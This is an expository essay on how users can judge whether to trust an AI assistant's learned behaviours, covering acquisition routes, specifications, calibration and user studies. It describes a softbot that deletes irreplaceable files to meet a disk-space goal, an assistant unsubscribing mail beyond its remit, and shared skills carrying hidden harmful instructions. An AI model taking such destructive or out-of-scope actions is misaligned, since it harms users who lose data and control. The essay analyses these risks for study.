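# How users can come to trust what an AI assistant has learned to do

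## How assistants acquire knowledge, and the question of trust this raises

An AI assistant is software that carries out tasks for a user, with some freedom in how it does them. It may sort mail, arrange meetings, fill in forms or buy things. Its makers cannot build in all the knowledge this takes, because much of it concerns the individual user, such as which messages matter, which meetings can move and how much is too much to pay for a train ticket. The assistant has to acquire this knowledge, and a user who hands over a task needs some reason to believe the assistant will do it as the user wants.

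Computer scientists were already working on this problem in the 1990s. Robert J. Hall, a researcher at AT&T, stated it in general form in 1996, and some of the basic vocabulary comes from him. *Method and apparatus for improving the trustworthiness of automated assistant processes* (Hall, 1997), a patent application, lists what a program needs before it can replace a human assistant. It must do tasks with little or no intervention, do them in line with the user's goals and priorities, and accept new, idiosyncratic tasks from the user, taking on part of the work of finding out how to do them. The last two requirements are in tension. Hall notes that if a designer restricts users to a fixed set of building blocks in a narrow domain, the resulting programs are fairly easy to check, but the assistant can do little outside that domain.

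Hall calls the knowledge or program code that an assistant uses to carry out a given task a *behaviour*. A behaviour is roughly a function from situations to actions. A situation is the behaviour's current state together with an incoming event, and the action may be to do nothing. For example, a behaviour for answering meeting requests has to produce a response when an invitation clashes with a dentist's appointment or comes from the user's boss, even though the user may never have thought about either case.

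### Four acquisition routes

An assistant can acquire a behaviour in four ways: someone programs it, the user demonstrates it, the assistant learns it from experience, or other people share it.

To **program** a behaviour is to write it down explicitly. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, give the example of Oval, a system whose users wrote rules that automatically sorted incoming mail into folders. (Such software is still usually called an *agent*.) Maes and Kozierok thought this required too much of ordinary people, who had to notice that an agent could help, take the initiative to create one, spell out its knowledge in an abstract language, and maintain the rules as their habits changed.

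Today's equivalent is the rules file. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps the contents of a file called CLAUDE.md in the model's context at every turn. Other tools have a similar convention called AGENTS.md. Users can write these files in plain English instead of an abstract language, which removes most of the effort. However, the computer executed an Oval rule as written, whereas a rules file is text for a large language model to read. Destefanis classes it as advisory, meaning that it is always present but the model is not guaranteed to act on it. A developer who needs a step to happen every time has to write a *hook*, a command that the surrounding software runs regardless of what the model does.

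A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, and what it learns about calendars or refunds is spread across those numbers. The model contains no written rule for declining an invitation or interpreting a user's instruction, so nobody can look up how it will do either.

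A user can also **demonstrate** a behaviour by doing the task and letting the assistant work out a procedure from the example. Cypher (1991) built Eager, a program of this kind, at Apple for HyperCard, an application in which users kept information on stacks of electronic cards. Eager ran in the background and looked for repetition. A user might copy "Trial info", words two to three of the first line of one card, and then "Some more good ideas", words two to five of the first line of the next. Eager would use the number of words on each line to infer that the user wanted everything from the second word to the last. Inferring a rule that covers new cases from those already seen is called *generalisation*.

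Eager highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would select next, but didn't display the rule itself. The user could carry on by hand and see whether the predictions were right. Once satisfied, the user clicked an icon, and Eager wrote a program to finish the job. Cypher tested Eager on seven people who had received no explanation of it. Three of them clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the green highlights. Yet all seven were uncomfortable with giving up control when Eager took over. In response, Cypher had Eager save a copy of anything it was about to change, and added a mode in which it paused for confirmation before each action.

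The counterpart today is the recorded workflow. The user records a task once, and the assistant turns the recording into steps it can repeat. The recording doesn't show which parts are essential. Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) describe an experiment in which a researcher, hidden behind a screen, played an agent named Turvy while users taught it to put headings on bibliography entries. In the dialogue they print, a composite of two users, the user types "88", the last two digits of a publication date. At the next entry, Turvy offers to type "88" again. The single example fit both a fixed "88" and a rule based on the date, and only the user knew which was right. Turvy still performed nearly all the edits on 14 of the 18 entries. The other four served as examples, and the user had to correct about four wrong predictions.

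Demonstrating a behaviour to an assistant is similar to letting it learn one, and Hall treats the two as related techniques. The main difference is that a learned behaviour builds up over weeks or months of ordinary use, often without the user meaning to teach anything. Maes and Kozierok built two agents that learned this way at MIT, a mail clerk and a calendar manager. Each time the user dealt with a message, the mail clerk stored a description of the situation (sender, recipients, keywords in the subject line, whether the user had replied) together with the action taken. When a new message arrived, the clerk measured its distance from every stored message, feature by feature. Features that had gone along with particular actions in the past counted for more, so the sender weighed heavily if it had usually determined which folder a message went to. The clerk then took the closest few cases,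 five for instance, and predicted the action that scored best among them.

The agent also computed a confidence level for each prediction. Confidence was high when the closest case supporting the prediction was much nearer than the closest case against it, when most of the neighbours agreed, and when enough of them were near. Maes and Kozierok defined two thresholds for this confidence level. The agent offered a suggestion above the "tell-me" threshold and acted without asking above the higher "do-it" threshold. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and so could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

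Current assistants learn largely through *memory*, meaning what they store from past sessions and use in later ones. When OpenAI made its default ChatGPT model more personal in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that the changes could increase both people's reliance on it and its access to their lives. Remembering something does not give an assistant permission to act on it. The developers' site AI Engineer gives the example of an assistant that remembers someone prefers afternoon meetings. This does not show that a particular meeting is still necessary, and neither the preference nor the need for a meeting permits the assistant to send an invitation. The "do-it" threshold was one way to connect what an assistant had learned with what it was allowed to do. Users chose how confident the assistant had to be about a habit before it could act on it.

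Finally, people can **share** behaviours. Learning from scratch is slow, and an agent that has seen only its own user's habits has little to go on in new situations. Hall's patent application allows for behaviours that come from other users or from a central library. Pattie Maes's group at MIT went further and let agents consult each other. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* reported in 1995 that an agent could post a query on a bulletin board asking what other agents would do in a given situation, and that over time it learned which of them were good sources for which kinds of information. Maes told an interviewer that year, in remarks archived by Elon University, that the group's agents had been learning the same things independently, and that collaboration let them start from "shared libraries of experience".

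In 2026, people mostly share *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, and often scripts, that an assistant loads to do a kind of task. As Destefanis describes the format, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which has a name, a short description and a body of instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. At the start of a session the model receives only the names and descriptions, which take up roughly a hundred tokens (word fragments) per skill. When it judges that a task matches a description, it reads the body. It normally runs the scripts without reading them and receives only their output. Anthropic, which introduced the format, published it as an open specification, and a skill written for one assistant will usually work in another. That makes skills easy to share and to offer through marketplaces, including for people who want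 to get something harmful into a stranger's assistant.

A skill is also a piece of programming, since somebody wrote it, and for its author it belongs with the rules file. Everyone else who downloads it is getting a shared behaviour, and they may know nothing about how the author arrived at it. As Destefanis puts it, a skill is inert text until a model reads it, so the user depends on the combination of skill and model.

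### Hall's question

In *Trusting Your Assistant* (1996), Hall criticized researchers for putting a great deal of work into giving assistants task knowledge and very little into the more basic question of why users should trust that knowledge. Hall points out that people will not willingly risk money, privacy or information unless they can trust the assistant to act in accord with their goals and priorities.

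Hall argues that people have grounds for trusting the software they use every day, and that these grounds don't extend to assistants. A commercial package has a published specification of what it should do and many users who find and report its faults, so a buyer benefits from their testing without taking part in it. An assistant's behaviour is typically idiosyncratic and unsupported. It may exist on only one person's computer, in which case the first person to discover a fault is the one it harms.

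This argument applies only partly to today's assistants. An assistant built on a large language model is a mass-market product, and mass use does reveal its general faults. But how it handles a particular person's mail depends on that person's rules file, memory and installed skills, and very possibly nobody else has the same combination. Popular skills are the exception, because a skill with thousands of users has something like the pool of fault-finders that Hall had in mind, provided that those users notice faults and have somewhere to report them.

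Maes had divided the subject differently two years earlier, in her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, lists her two questions. The first, *competence*, is how an agent acquires the knowledge it needs to decide when to help the user, what to help with and how. The second, *trust*, is how to guarantee that the user feels comfortable delegating tasks to it. The notes then apply both questions to the older approaches. Where users write their own rules, competence depends on the user, and trust depends on whether they trust their own programming. Where an engineer builds in expert knowledge, the user may not know the system's limits or how it works. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes said in the 1995 interview. Her preferred solution was an agent that starts out knowing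 little and improves gradually, which gives the user time to learn how it makes decisions.

Hall and Maes both write about trust, but they ask different questions. Maes's question is about how the user feels, so a designer could in principle answer it with a friendly interface. Hall asks whether the assistant's behaviour conforms to the user's goals. He proposes that the user validate a behaviour piece by piece as new situations arise, and this is meant to work however the assistant acquired the behaviour. Tests of Eager show that users' comfort may not match the evidence available to them. Three users accepted its program without looking at the evidence on the screen, but were still uneasy. The question now asked about language-model assistants is closer to Hall's. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask when users' trust is justified,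 and answer that it depends on the assistant's competence (here in the everyday sense of ability) and its alignment.

### The personal agents of late 2026

When Eager made a mistake, it spoiled a stack of HyperCard cards, which could be restored from a saved copy. An assistant that sends email or spends money can do damage that a saved copy can't undo, and by the end of 2026 such assistants are consumer products. Meta launched Muse in September for adults in the United States. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Muse works on its own toward a goal the user gives it, and can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) reported that it can also make payments.

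OpenAI released its rival agents, called Dots, the same month to subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that they can sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager. One check is that subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), which also reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

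OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Before the user sees anything, the assistant has judged that this is the same television, that the policy covers it and that the refund is worth requesting. Some of the knowledge behind those judgements may come from the model's training, some from memory, and some from a skill or an instruction that the user has forgotten writing, and the user often cannot tell which. To decide whether to depend on the assistant, the user can read what it has learned, ask for its reasons, look at its track record and at tests, approve its actions case by case, ask for a proof that its behaviour meets an explicit specification, or rely on what other people say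 about it.

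## What correctness and warranted trust mean

Users read an assistant's rules, test it or ask other people about it to find out whether it will do a task correctly. A behaviour can be correct in the sense that it meets its *specification*, an explicit statement of what the behaviour must and must not do, or in the wider sense that it serves the user's goals and priorities, including those that nobody wrote down. Hall means the wider sense when he asks for a trustworthy assistant.

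Suppose a user wants to keep Friday afternoons for writing, and tells a calendar assistant to decline every invitation for a Friday between noon and six. Checking that the assistant always follows this rule is *verification*, which tests whether a behaviour meets its specification. Verification won't reveal that the user would have made an exception for a daughter's school concert. Finding that out takes *validation*, checking that a behaviour, or its specification, matches what the user wants. A computer can do some verification alone, and can sometimes prove the result mathematically. Validation has to involve the user at some point, and often the user doesn't know what they want until the case comes up.

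### A plan that reaches its goal

An assistant can be correct in the narrow sense of carrying out its instruction and still do harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a user who tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot succeeds, but the user then discovers that it made room by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

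The softbot relies on a *planner*, a program that takes a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and a list of possible actions with the conditions each one needs and the effects it has. The planner searches for a sequence of actions whose combined effects bring about the goal. Any plan it returns will reach the goal, so long as the descriptions are accurate and nothing else interferes. The plan that deleted the documents met the goal, since disk use fell below 90% and the goal did not mention documents. A softbot that stopped at 91% because everything left on the disk was worth keeping would have failed to meet the specification but served the user better.

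Weld and Etzioni's remedy was to give the planner standing constraints alongside the goal of the moment. The stronger kind is called *dont-disturb*. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of the condition C that was true before the plan began is still true after each of its actions. To protect documents, the user could write the constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file))

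where f stands for any file. In words, everything that is now either on tape or still a file must remain one or the other. The softbot may delete a file that has a copy on tape, but not the only copy.

The constraint forbids new violations but does not require the softbot to repair old ones. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a rule that keeps all of one person's files unreadable to others. If one of those files is already readable, the softbot can leave it that way, but it must not make any others readable. One advantage of this wording is that constraints can never contradict one another, because a softbot that changes nothing satisfies all of them.

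Suppose the planner now considers deleting paper.tex to free some space. Before adding the action to the plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Deleting paper.tex breaks the tape constraint if no copy of paper.tex is on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

- *Disavow* the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails here because paper.tex does exist.
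- *Confront* it, if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. This fails too, because deleting a file always removes it.
- *Evade* it by making the constraint true in another way, which here means copying paper.tex to tape.
- *Refuse* to use the action and look for another plan.

Dont-disturb takes priority over direct orders. If the softbot can free space only by destroying the sole copy of something valuable, Weld and Etzioni want it to refuse.

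That would be too strict for changes that are harmless if temporary. To search old mail, for example, a softbot may need to uncompress the files first. A weaker constraint, *restore*, covers such cases. A plan satisfies restore(compressed(f)) if every file that was compressed at the start is compressed again at the end, except where the goal requires otherwise. The user's goal takes priority over restore, so if the only way to reach it leaves a file uncompressed, the softbot should go ahead. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds whatever cleanup it can. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this order can go wrong, since the planner may choose an action whose side effects can't be undone, even when another action would have had none.

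### What nobody thought to forbid

Hall accepts that such a planner guarantees a plan that is correct with respect to the stated specification. He objects that users have great difficulty stating a complete and correct specification, with enough detail for all the unexpected situations that may arise while the plan is running. It is also hard to rule out plans that do exactly what the user specified but violate a more important goal that the user never stated.

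Standing constraints reduce this burden. The user writes the tape rule once, and it applies to every later task, including unforeseen ones. But it prevents only the harm that its author thought of. Under the tape rule, a softbot could free space by deleting the settings of a program that the user needs for a deadline in an hour, because a copy exists on tape. The guarantee also depends on how the actions are described. Weld and Etzioni require each description to list every change the action makes, and if a description omits one, the planner can't check that change against the constraint.

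Weld and Etzioni had already conceded much of this. They do not claim that their constraints are the "right" way to formalise harm. Their planner assumes that the softbot has complete and correct information about the initial state and that nothing else changes the world while it works. They call weakening these assumptions the most important open problem. They also considered giving the softbot a *utility function*, a ranking of all possible states of the world, which could express how much one lost file matters compared with another. The planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to examine every possible plan. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to write down the ranking, so a utility function does not answer Hall.

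A language model learns a good deal from its training text about what people mind losing, and it may well leave the only copy of a thesis alone without being told to. The user therefore has less to write down. Weld and Etzioni's softbot, however, had a list of constraints that anyone could read and a guarantee that it would respect them. A language model has no such list, so the user discovers that a constraint is missing when the assistant breaks it.

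Since nobody can foresee everything, Hall also requires an assistant to fail gracefully. In a situation that nobody has validated, it should do something safe, such as stopping in a way the user chose beforehand or asking whether the next action is acceptable. Being able to reach the goal doesn't guarantee this. The restore constraint, for instance, applies only once the whole plan has run, so if the disk fills up halfway through the search of the old mail, the softbot may leave a dozen files uncompressed without violating the definition. Weld and Etzioni could ignore such cases because they assumed that every action has exactly its predicted effect.

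### Trust and reliance

*Trustworthiness* is a property of the assistant, while trust is an attitude or disposition of the user, who may trust an untrustworthy assistant or distrust a trustworthy one. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and other automatic systems, and found that researchers had defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention or an action. They define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They report that the most widely used definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This second definition is more useful for someone delegating tasks, so *trust* here means a user's willingness to depend on the assistant when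 it could go wrong and the user would bear the consequences.

*Reliance* is what the user does, either letting the assistant act or accepting its result. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other things affect it too. Operators who trust a machine may not use it if switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A tired user with forty messages to clear may accept an assistant's drafts without much confidence in them. A company that counts how often users click "accept" is measuring reliance, and can't infer from the count how much they trust the assistant.

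Both too much trust and too little cause problems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the first kind of failure *misuse* and the second *disuse*.

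### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Many philosophers would object to saying that we trust an AI assistant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, most philosophers who work on trust would deny that we trust a chair or the weather, even though we rely on the chair not to collapse and the weather not to turn suddenly cold, and are vulnerable if they do.

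In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting people means depending on their good will, rather than on their habits, their fears or their interest in profit. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, whereas someone who trusts can be betrayed. Baier adds that people can go on relying after trust has gone. For example, after someone has poisoned items on the local shop's shelves, they may keep buying food there because they count on the new security guards.

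On this view, users can rely on an assistant but cannot trust it, because it has no good will to depend on. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) considers this objection. The paper grants that an AI system has no real intentions, but argues that "trust" describes the relationship better than "reliance" because people attribute intentions to the system anyway.

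This reply explains why users feel betrayed by software, but it doesn't show that the software has good will. Whether anything inside a language model deserves to be called good will is a hard question, and an ordinary user couldn't detect it anyway. The objection still allows for "trust" in the sense of willingness to depend, but it changes the kind of evidence that should count.

Between people, warmth and a sincere apology are some evidence of good will, which is a reason to expect decent treatment in future. An assistant's warm manner comes from its training and is weak evidence that it will file the next message correctly, so the user has to look for evidence of dependable habits instead.

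When something unforeseen happens, a person's good will is a better guide to what they will do than their habits are. A reader of Baier's article suggested that a child sent to post an important letter has no discretion. Baier replied that surprises are common, and recalled that the authorities in Washington sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A well-meaning child who finds the mailbox sealed will probably bring the letter home. A user who knows only how an assistant has behaved in routine situations has less reason to expect it to respond sensibly to a surprise.

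Supervising an assistant also differs from supervising a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others, and give them no chance to prove themselves, may rely on them but do not trust them. Checking up on a friend can damage the friendship. Reading an assistant's logs or limiting its spending doesn't wrong it, so the only drawback for the user is the time and effort involved.

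The people behind an assistant can still betray its users. A developer can break a promise about what the assistant does with private data, and someone who writes a shared skill can hide something harmful in it. When a user trusts an assistant because they trust its developer, Jacovi and colleagues treat this as an indirect form of trust between people.

Baier also points out that trust is usually trust *with* something, and that it has limits. A babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. An assistant that has permission to sort someone's mail makes the same mistake if it unsubscribes them from half of it. Even an assistant with perfect good will would need to know the limits of its job.

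### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues start their definition of trustworthiness from those limits. They hold that a user always trusts an AI system to do something in particular, which they call a *contract*. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. An assistant can be trustworthy for "never sends money without asking" but not for "answers my mail as I would". They insist that the contract be explicit, since otherwise a user may assume one that the developer never meant to keep. Hall's difficulty applies here too, because the contract that matters most to users is that the assistant serves their goals, and they can't write that contract out in full.

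Trust is *warranted*, on this account, when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a system with a polished screen design. Well-funded projects tend to have both good design and good predictions. But users who trust the system because of its design would trust it just as much if someone ruined its predictions, so their trust is unwarranted, even if the system always performs well.

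They propose an experiment based on this definition. Researchers first measure how much people trust the system. They then change how good it really is, for instance by impairing it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measure people's trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Individual users can't run this experiment on their own assistants, but they can apply the same idea to the evidence they have. Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that would have looked different if the assistant had been correct less often. Lee and See sort what people know about a machine into three kinds: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Any of these can warrant trust if it meets this condition. A list of completed tasks doesn't meet it if "completed" only means that the assistant reached the end.

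*Calibration*, a different property, is the match between how far a user trusts the assistant and how often it is right. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. Someone can be well calibrated by luck. A user may be about 80% confident in an assistant because it has a pleasant voice, and it may happen to be right 80% of the time. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) puts it, not all appropriate trust needs to be warranted. But if a software update changes the assistant's accuracy and not its voice, the user's trust may stay the same and no longer match the accuracy.

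A general inclination to trust machines does not necessarily lead people to misplace their trust. Lee and See review an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), which measured people's complacency about automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. As a possible explanation, Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

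### Eighty right results in a hundred

Even good calibration on average is not enough, as a made-up case shows. An assistant gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and the user looks over each result and accepts or rejects it.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right results | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong results | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The user examines every result from an assistant that is 80% accurate and accepts 90% of them. Out of every 100 results, the user accepts 75 of the 80 that are right and 15 of the 20 that are wrong. The user therefore misses three quarters of the errors, even though the acceptance rate looks reasonable, if a little generous, and 83% of the accepted results are right.

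Checking has achieved little. If the user had accepted all 100 results without looking, 80 decisions would have been right. With checking, the user accepts 75 right results and rejects 5 wrong ones, which is also 80 right decisions. The user has caught five errors but also rejected five right results. That is a gain if a wrong payment does more harm than a needlessly rejected one, but the user has also spent time looking at 100 results.

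If an assistant gets 80 of 100 results right, a user who accepts 80 of them has an acceptance rate that matches the assistant's accuracy. A user who picked the 80 at random would accept 16 of the 20 errors on average, while one who could tell right from wrong would accept none. Both have the same acceptance rate, so it doesn't show whether a user can recognize errors.

The user lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell which results are wrong. Lee and See have a related notion, *specificity*, for trust that varies with the circumstances and with the part of a system in use. Jacovi and colleagues claim that trusting a model to be correct depends on knowing the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They describe a model that is right only half the time but whose errors fall mostly on certain kinds of case. Users who know which kinds can depend on it for the rest.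 If the 20 errors in the example all concerned messages in French, a user who knew this could accept every other result without checking it.

### How well users judge language models

People know in general that language models make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. These answers are self-reported and predate the arrival of personal agents for consumers. The figures are also averages, and the user in the example could have given the same answers.

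In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured discrimination by showing 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asking them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The models, now old, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

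Participants generally believed the models to be more accurate than they were. Their stated confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 29 percentage points, mostly through overestimation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the models' accuracy on it no better. Part of the overestimation comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right, and participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too confident.

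That choice doesn't explain the discrimination results as easily. Steyvers and colleagues took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and measured how often a participant gave the correct one the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The user in the worked example would score 0.59 if ties count as half.

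Steyvers and colleagues also extracted the probability that each model internally assigned to its own answer. These probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, which made them a better guide to correctness than the models' explanations. When the wording of the explanations reflected that internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", participants' judgements improved in both calibration and discrimination. Their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew when to doubt the model but did not know the right answer. Knowing when to doubt the assistant may be more useful to users who delegate tasks, because they can stop an action without knowing what the assistant should have done instead.

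Still, a model's own confidence is far from perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that scores for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would have to discard more than half of its correct answers.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether users learn from experience which assistants deserve their trust. Their design is close to the one Jacovi and colleagues propose, because they varied how good the assistant was and observed what people did. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor,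 for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the advisor still had.

Across the experiments, when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, very little of this trust was warranted, because making the assistant worse did not reduce it.

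Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time.

The setting was hard in some ways, because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, which is about chance, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. The wrong assistant was also instructed to argue for false answers, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are scattered among good results. But a user who delegates a task often can't judge the result either, and the feedback from everyday use is uneven. A user will find out at the restaurant that an assistant booked a table for the wrong evening, but may never find out that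 it archived a message they would have wanted to answer.

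## Whether it matters how the knowledge was acquired

Users are poor at telling an assistant's right results from its wrong ones, so they naturally consider where a behaviour came from. They may trust a filing rule because they wrote it themselves, or distrust a skill because a language model wrote it. Hall disregards the source of a behaviour because his method checks every behaviour in the same way.

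The argument for treating every route alike has four steps:

1. A behaviour is correct if, in each situation that arises, it produces an action that fits the user's goals and priorities.
2. Whether an action fits depends on the situation, the action and the goals. The way the assistant acquired the behaviour does not come into it.
3. So if two behaviours produce the same action in every situation, either both are correct or neither is, even if one came from a careful engineer and the other from a lucky guess.
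4. A check that compares actions with goals can therefore serve for a behaviour from any route.

If a behaviour is a function from situations to actions, it is hard to argue that how an assistant learned it affects whether it is correct. A user may still object to the origin for other reasons, such as privacy. For example, they may not want an assistant to answer mail in a style it picked up from a colleague's private messages, even if the replies are correct.

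The same method of checking can work however an assistant acquired its knowledge, but it doesn't cover every situation. Someone who has reviewed a calendar assistant's answers to forty invitations knows how it handled those forty. They have to estimate how it will handle others, and knowing how it learned to answer invitations may help them do that.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from how anyone shows it to be right. Hans Reichenbach named these the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification* in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), as Richardson recounts in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*. A chemist might get the idea of a ring-shaped molecule from a dream, but other chemists would judge the idea by the experiments. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, quotes Reichenbach's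 remark that "the act of discovery escapes logical analysis". In Reichenbach's terms, how an assistant acquired its knowledge is a matter of discovery, while Hall's check is a matter of justification.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Reichenbach himself wanted philosophers to reconstruct scientists' thinking in a form that logic could evaluate, rather than ignore it. The article also describes an older view that a good method of discovery also proves what it finds. Newton held that propositions deduced from phenomena were more secure than those supported only by testing their consequences. Christiaan Huygens relied on testing consequences. The view that an idea's merit has nothing to do with how someone reached it became common only when his approach spread in the nineteenth century.

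An assistant can acquire knowledge by a route like Newton's. If the assumptions behind Weld and Etzioni's planner hold, knowing that a plan came from it is enough to prove that the plan meets its specification. Users would gain nothing by verifying the plan again, though they would still have to validate it. The other routes provide no such proof. A rule that a user wrote, or a habit that an assistant picked up, may fail even in the cases it was meant for.

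### The reliabilist objection

A more general challenge comes from the theory of knowledge, where Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) argues that whether a belief is justified depends on what causes it. Goldman imagines Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning or a hasty guess. The belief could not be false, since it is a mathematical truth, but Nelson is not justified in holding it. The paper led to a theory called *process reliabilism*. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a belief is justified if and only if it was formed by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs.

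An assistant that learned a behaviour from three coincidences seems to be in Nelson's position. Even if the behaviour is right, a user who depends on it is merely lucky. On this view, how the assistant learned the behaviour matters a great deal.

The reply is that the user's belief that the behaviour is correct is what needs justification, and this belief can have a different cause from the behaviour itself. Suppose Nelson later works through a sound proof of what he guessed. Goldman counts whatever sustains a belief among its causes, along with whatever started it, so the proof can justify a belief that began as a guess. Similarly, a user who has checked a behaviour now believes it is correct because of the check. If the check is a reliable way of forming beliefs, the user's belief is justified however the assistant learned the behaviour. Reliabilism is therefore compatible with Hall's position,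 provided that the check is reliable.

That condition makes the origin of the knowledge relevant again, because a check that finds one kind of fault may miss another. Trying a behaviour on ten ordinary messages will probably expose a rule that files everything in the wrong folder, but probably not a missing case that comes up twice a year or a harmful instruction whose author anticipated such a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *global* reliability, which is how well a method does across all or many of its uses, from *local* reliability, which concerns scenarios linked to the one in question. A user's check can be globally reliable but locally unreliable for the fault they are most likely to meet. Knowing what usually goes wrong with each way of acquiring knowledge therefore helps a user choose a check.

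### What usually goes wrong on each route

In *TellMe*, Gil, Ratnakar and Fritz describe ordinary human instruction as full of omissions, ambiguities and unintentional errors. Their 2011 system, also called TellMe, let people who were not programmers teach it procedures in typed English. In one session, a user teaching it an aircraft's routine for finding oil spills at sea told it to find a spill, descend, and later "record GPS reading", without saying where. TellMe's top interpretation was the position after the descent, but it also offered the position where the aircraft had first found the spill. The user chose the second, so an assistant that acted on its top interpretation without checking would have recorded the wrong place.

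A programmed behaviour can also fail because its building blocks are wrong. Hall notes that letting users combine ready-made blocks works only if the blocks are complete, correct and compatible. For example, a user might write the rule "put mail from my family at the top", which is just what they want, but if the block for "family" identifies relatives by surname, the rule will miss a sister who changed her name when she married.

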